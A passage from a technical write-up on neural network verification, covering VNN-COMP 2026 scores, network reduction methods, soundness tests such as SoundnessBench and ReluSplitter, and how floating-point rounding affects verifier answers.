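- The networks would be the same trained files, and the properties would include some with known counterexamples, to expose false proofs.
- One current verifier would check the original and every reduced network.
- A single time limit would cover building the reduced network, verifying it, refining it and any final attempt on the original.
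- A proof would count only if it carried over to the original network. At present, LiNNA would score zero on this measure.

The test would also need three controls. Running the verifier alone on the original network would show whether reduction helps at all. Running it after removing stable neurons exactly, as REDNet does, would show whether approximation gains anything further. Running bound propagation alone on the original network would identify cases that the bounds are enough to decide, which may include the raised output limit of Cohen and colleagues.

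A comparison should count it in a method's favor if one reduced network can be reused for many questions. If building the network takes B seconds and each question then takes s seconds less, the time saved equals the building time after B/s questions. If the smaller network saved half a second per question, LiNNA's greedy version, which takes 47 seconds to build the network, would reach that point after 94 questions, and its variance-based version, which takes 1 second, would reach it after two.

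Much of what such a test needs already exists. The competition's organisers have published their evaluation platform, which can run on a laboratory's own server, so researchers could try a reduction method on the competition's questions without entering. The competition has also adopted VNN-LIB 2.0, a new format for stating properties, which can refer to several networks at once. Researchers could use it to ask a verifier whether a reduced network stays within a given distance of the original on a whole region. DeepAbstract and LiNNA lack this information. Answering the question would mean analysing both networks together, so it would probably be worthwhile only if the answer could be reused for many later questions.

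### The 2026 competition

Thirteen tools competed in VNN-COMP. The organisers ran them on rented cloud machines of equal cost. Each team could choose a machine with many processor cores and no GPU, or one of two machines with fewer cores and a GPU. Whoever proposed a question set its time limit. Teams also supplied the settings for their tools, so a result reflects some tuning as well as the method.

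A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150. Each benchmark was a set of related questions. The best tool on a benchmark received a score of 100, and the others were scored in proportion to their points. The main track had 24 benchmarks, so the highest possible total was 2,400. The wrong answers in the table include those whose counterexample was missing or failed the organisers' check.

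| Tool | Score | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
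| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

Each question counts for more in a small benchmark than in a large one. Each of the 12 questions about safety certificates for control systems was worth up to 8.3 points toward the total score, while each of the 1,080 questions about classifying sentences was worth less than 0.1. The choice of benchmarks therefore matters, and the team behind α,β-CROWN proposed seven of the 24. Other teams also proposed benchmarks, and a benchmark entered the main track only if at least half of the participants voted for it.

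The penalty also affected the ranking. NeuralSAT, which combines bound propagation with techniques from logic solvers, answered 963 of the sentence questions correctly and 86 incorrectly. That gave it 9,630 − 12,900 = −3,270 points, which counts as 0 for the benchmark. If it had answered "unknown" on those 86 questions, it would have scored 89.2 there and overtaken PyRAT for third place in the ranking by about one point.

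Vibecheck, a verifier built in two months with Claude Code (mostly using the model Opus 4.8), reached 97% of the score of the winner, α,β-CROWN, and gave no wrong answers. More than half of the remaining gap came from a single benchmark on recognising traffic signs, where Vibecheck found 22 counterexamples and α,β-CROWN found 36. Vibecheck's developers, Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, were also on the team for nnenum, an older verifier that finished eleventh. nnenum ran without a GPU and entered only about half the benchmarks, so comparing it with Vibecheck isn't a clean test of AI-written code. But Vibecheck's result suggests that building a competitive tool from published techniques no longer takes years of programming.

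The organisers don't know the true answer to most questions, so they accept a claim that a property holds unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. As a result, some answers count as proofs when they are not. SobolBox samples inputs and searches for extreme outputs, and its positive results are, according to its own description, "high-confidence but unsound". NNV and n2v can use a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

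ACT's result on two small vision transformers, which are image classifiers built on the attention layers used in language models, needs checking. ACT reported that all 200 properties hold, while α,β-CROWN proved 123 and no tool found a counterexample. The benchmark leaves out most properties for which an attack could find a counterexample, and its proposers warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers. The score therefore doesn't show whether ACT has a better method for these networks or a bug.

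### How far bounds go without case splitting

SuperSimple uses only attacks and bound propagation. It proved 544 properties, 27% of the winner's total, but found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner. Attacks are therefore enough to find most counterexamples, while most proofs need more than bound propagation.

The share of proofs depends heavily on the benchmark:

| Benchmark | Proved by SuperSimple | Proved by α,β-CROWN |
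|---|---|---|
| Malware classification | 120 | 121 |
| 7x250 image networks | 21 | 25 |
| MNIST digits with a learned distortion | 53 | 64 |
| ACAS Xu | 54 | 139 |
| Sentence classification | 161 | 418 |
| Networks made harder by ReluSplitter, with their originals | 28 | 96 |
| Database and video-streaming networks | 26 | 194 |
| Image networks trained to be provably robust | 0 | 27 |

The figure of 27% understates what bounds can do. SuperSimple ran without a GPU, while the winner had one. The CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and vision transformer benchmarks also excluded properties that plain CROWN could prove. SuperSimple proved no properties on these three, and the winner proved 389. Without these benchmarks, SuperSimple's share rises to 34%. Both percentages also include networks that SuperSimple may have been unable to read or to process in time.

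SuperSimple differs from DeepPoly in that it tunes the slopes of the lower lines if plain CROWN fails, so the original DeepPoly would probably have proved somewhat fewer properties.

### No entrant lists neuron merging

None of the thirteen tool descriptions mentions merging neurons or building a reduced network. The descriptions of NeuralSAT and nnenum use "abstraction" to mean simplified sets of values rather than smaller networks. CORA includes Ladner and Althoff's reduction method, but its team leaves the method out of its competition description.

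The descriptions are short, so they might omit some reduction that a tool uses. But a team would probably have mentioned merging if it had given them a large advantage. One likely reason for its absence is that ten of the thirteen tools ran on machines with a GPU. A GPU handles large matrices quickly, so removing rows and columns saves less time than it would on an ordinary processor. Another likely reason is that the leading tools use much of their computation for splitting, and removing stable neurons does not reduce the number of cases.

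The competition also does little to show one advantage of merging, which is that the same interval network or GINNACER abstraction can be used to check any number of properties. The competition starts a new run for each question, and many benchmarks have only one or a few questions about each network. A benchmark with thousands of questions about one network, and credit for work done in advance, would suit these methods better.

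### Testing the verifiers

Comparing verifiers' results can't reveal an error when only one verifier returns a result. In 2023 Marabou reported every property in the vision transformer benchmark as proved, and no other tool could refute these results. They later turned out to be unsound because of a problem in how Marabou used an external solver.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, address this by training networks with hidden counterexamples. For a given input, they pick a random point near the edge of the surrounding box and train the network to give it the wrong label, while also training it to resist attacks everywhere else in the box. Because these aims conflict, they require the wrong label to score only slightly higher than the correct one at that point, since a large margin would make the point easier for attacks to find. They also reuse the attack points from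 the last 300 rounds, because correcting only the newest ones tended to undo earlier corrections.

To test whether verifiers falsely claim proofs, researchers planted 260 counterexamples in 26 small networks. They then ran strong attacks and discarded every counterexample the attacks found, which left 206. Each network also has properties without a planted counterexample, so verifier developers can't assume that every property is false.

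The test found false proofs in three verifiers. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both failed on networks with average pooling, which replaces each small patch of values with its average. Both computed bounds with the library auto_LiRPA, which gave wrong bounds without a warning when neighbouring patches overlapped or had gaps between them. The library's developers fixed the bug after receiving the test cases. The 2023 version of Marabou gave 29 false proofs on one tanh network and two vision transformers. Marabou's developers suspect a problem involving the external solver Gurobi, but the exact cause is unknown.

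The shared bug shows that agreement between two tools is weak evidence if they use the same code. SuperSimple also builds on auto_LiRPA, so its agreement with α,β-CROWN is weaker evidence than agreement with a tool written separately.

A verifier that runs out of time on every question in SoundnessBench will produce no false proofs. Zhou and colleagues set the limit at 100 seconds per question. PyRAT gave no false proofs, but on the simplest convolutional networks it proved only 25% of the properties without a planted counterexample, while α,β-CROWN proved up to 45%.

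SAT ReLU, the benchmark built from logic formulas, tests for errors in both directions because every answer is known. Half of its 100 formulas can be satisfied and the other half cannot. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright answered all 100 correctly. Agate gave 42 wrong answers, SuperSimple 14 and CORA one.

The purpose-built tests, SAT ReLU and the competition's version of SoundnessBench, contain only 160 of the 3,373 questions but account for every wrong answer that α,β-CROWN, CORA and SuperSimple gave in the main track. α,β-CROWN made its only error on SoundnessBench, which its own team had proposed, and lost first place on that benchmark as a result.

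ReluSplitter generates benchmarks that test a verifier's speed more than its soundness. According to *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks*, many existing benchmarks have become trivial, while the harder ones often remain unsolvable. Training new networks takes a lot of computation and produces verification problems with unknown answers. ReluSplitter instead rewrites an existing network so that it computes the same function with more unstable neurons, which means any known answer to the original problem also holds for the new one.

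A simple identity shows how such a rewrite can work. Suppose a neuron's total z always lies between 1 and 3. The neuron is always active, so it outputs z, and DeepPoly represents it exactly. The expression

2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z)

also equals z, but both of its ReLUs are unstable. DeepPoly can now place the result only within 1 of z. It still finds the correct overall range of 1 to 3, but it loses part of the relation to z, and later layers may need that relation for terms to cancel.

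In 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 questions in the ReluSplitter benchmark, which mixes rewritten networks with their originals. NeuralSAT solved 108 and PyRAT 94. The rewritten networks would also make a good test for network reduction. In the example, the original neuron can replace the two new ones exactly, so one could check whether a reduction method finds it. REDNet would not, because it removes only stable neurons.

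### When rounding changes the answer

Some disagreements between verifiers come from rounding rather than bugs. On a typical computer, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. If a property requires the output to be at most 0.6, whether it holds depends on the order of addition. Different processors and GPUs add long sums in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on different machines.

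*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports two sets of scores because some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another. One set counts only exact violations, and the other allows a tolerance of one millionth.

This small tolerance had a large effect on some scores. On the 2025 version of SoundnessBench, NeuralSAT reported 12 proofs and CORA reported 18, although α,β-CROWN had a counterexample for every question. All 30 reported proofs earned points without the tolerance and incurred penalties with it, and NeuralSAT's score on the benchmark fell from 84 to 0. On CIFAR-100, NNV reported proofs of 190 of 200 properties and had the top score of 100 without the tolerance. With it, 19 of those proofs counted as wrong, NNV's score fell to 0, and its overall rank dropped from fifth to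 sixth.

SoundnessBench may be especially sensitive to rounding errors because its planted counterexamples lie very close to inputs with the correct label. In two of the original networks, Zhou and colleagues measured average distances of 0.00026 and 0.00073. These small distances make the counterexamples hard for attacks to find, but probably also leave some of them within the range of rounding errors.

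The organisers tightened the rules for 2026. The input of a counterexample must now satisfy the specification exactly, and the organisers compute the output themselves with one fixed version of the software. An exact violation earns full points and refutes any claim of a proof. An output within 0.0001 of a violation also earns full points but can't be used to penalise another tool.

Two contradictory answers can therefore both earn points, and the published totals show that this happened. In the extended track, which covers less widely supported benchmarks, one set of 50 questions concerns a car's adaptive cruise control. α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs, and Vibecheck and PyRAT each received credit for 17 counterexamples. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one question had both a credited proof and a credited counterexample.

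Verifiers could avoid many of these borderline cases by proving a slightly stronger property, for example that the correct label leads by at least 0.0001 instead of by any positive amount. Rounding errors in the verifier's own bounds would still need outward rounding like DeepPoly's. Some proofs would also fail under the stronger property, though probably few on ordinary networks.

Rounding affects reduction methods too. REDNet and ReluSplitter preserve the network's function in exact arithmetic, but they change the order of the calculations. A counterexample right at the boundary can therefore be valid for the rewritten network and invalid for the original. Running the original network on every counterexample, as refinement loops already do, catches this error, but there is no equally simple check for a borderline proof.

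### Changes since 2025

The competition ranked 7 tools on 16 main benchmarks in 2025 and 13 tools on 24 benchmarks in 2026. Total scores from the two years are not comparable, so the table gives each tool's score as a share of the maximum. For 2025, it uses the results without tolerance.

| Tool | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 98% | 98% |
| NeuralSAT | 89% | 72% |
| PyRAT | 77% | 76% |
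| CORA | 62% | 44% |
| NNV | 50% | 48% |
| nnenum | 46% | 20% |
| SobolBox | 37% | 19% |

A tool's share can fall without the tool getting worse. Seven of the eight added benchmarks came from the 2025 extended track and include large or unusual networks that some tools can't handle. CORA, for example, solved no questions on any of the eight. NeuralSAT's wrong answers also reduced its score to zero on two benchmarks in 2026.

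Results on single benchmarks are somewhat more informative, but small differences between the years mean little because many of the questions change. For example, α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 sentence questions in both years, but the number of true properties fell from 433 to 418, so some of the questions must have changed.

ACAS Xu is an exception because it uses the same properties each year, but it has become so easy that it no longer separates the best tools. Three tools solved all 186 questions in 2025, and three did so in 2026. Weaker tools still have room to improve. NNV, for example, went from 110 solved questions to 177. On the vision transformers, the winner seems to have stalled, proving 125 properties in 2025 and 123 in 2026. It did better on CIFAR-100, going from 129 answers to 160 out of 200, although a different draw of images could explain part of the gain.

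Hardware can affect a tool's results. PyRAT, for example, ran without a GPU in 2025 and with one in 2026. The number of proofs it produced rose from 40 to 163 on the database and video-streaming networks, and from 9 to 39 on SAT ReLU. Its developers also changed the software, so the GPU may not account for the whole increase.

In both years the organisers concluded that the best tools combine bound propagation on a GPU with branch and bound. They also listed the same two goals for future competitions: a fixed set of scored benchmarks to track progress from year to year, and a requirement that verifiers produce checkable proofs when they claim a property holds.
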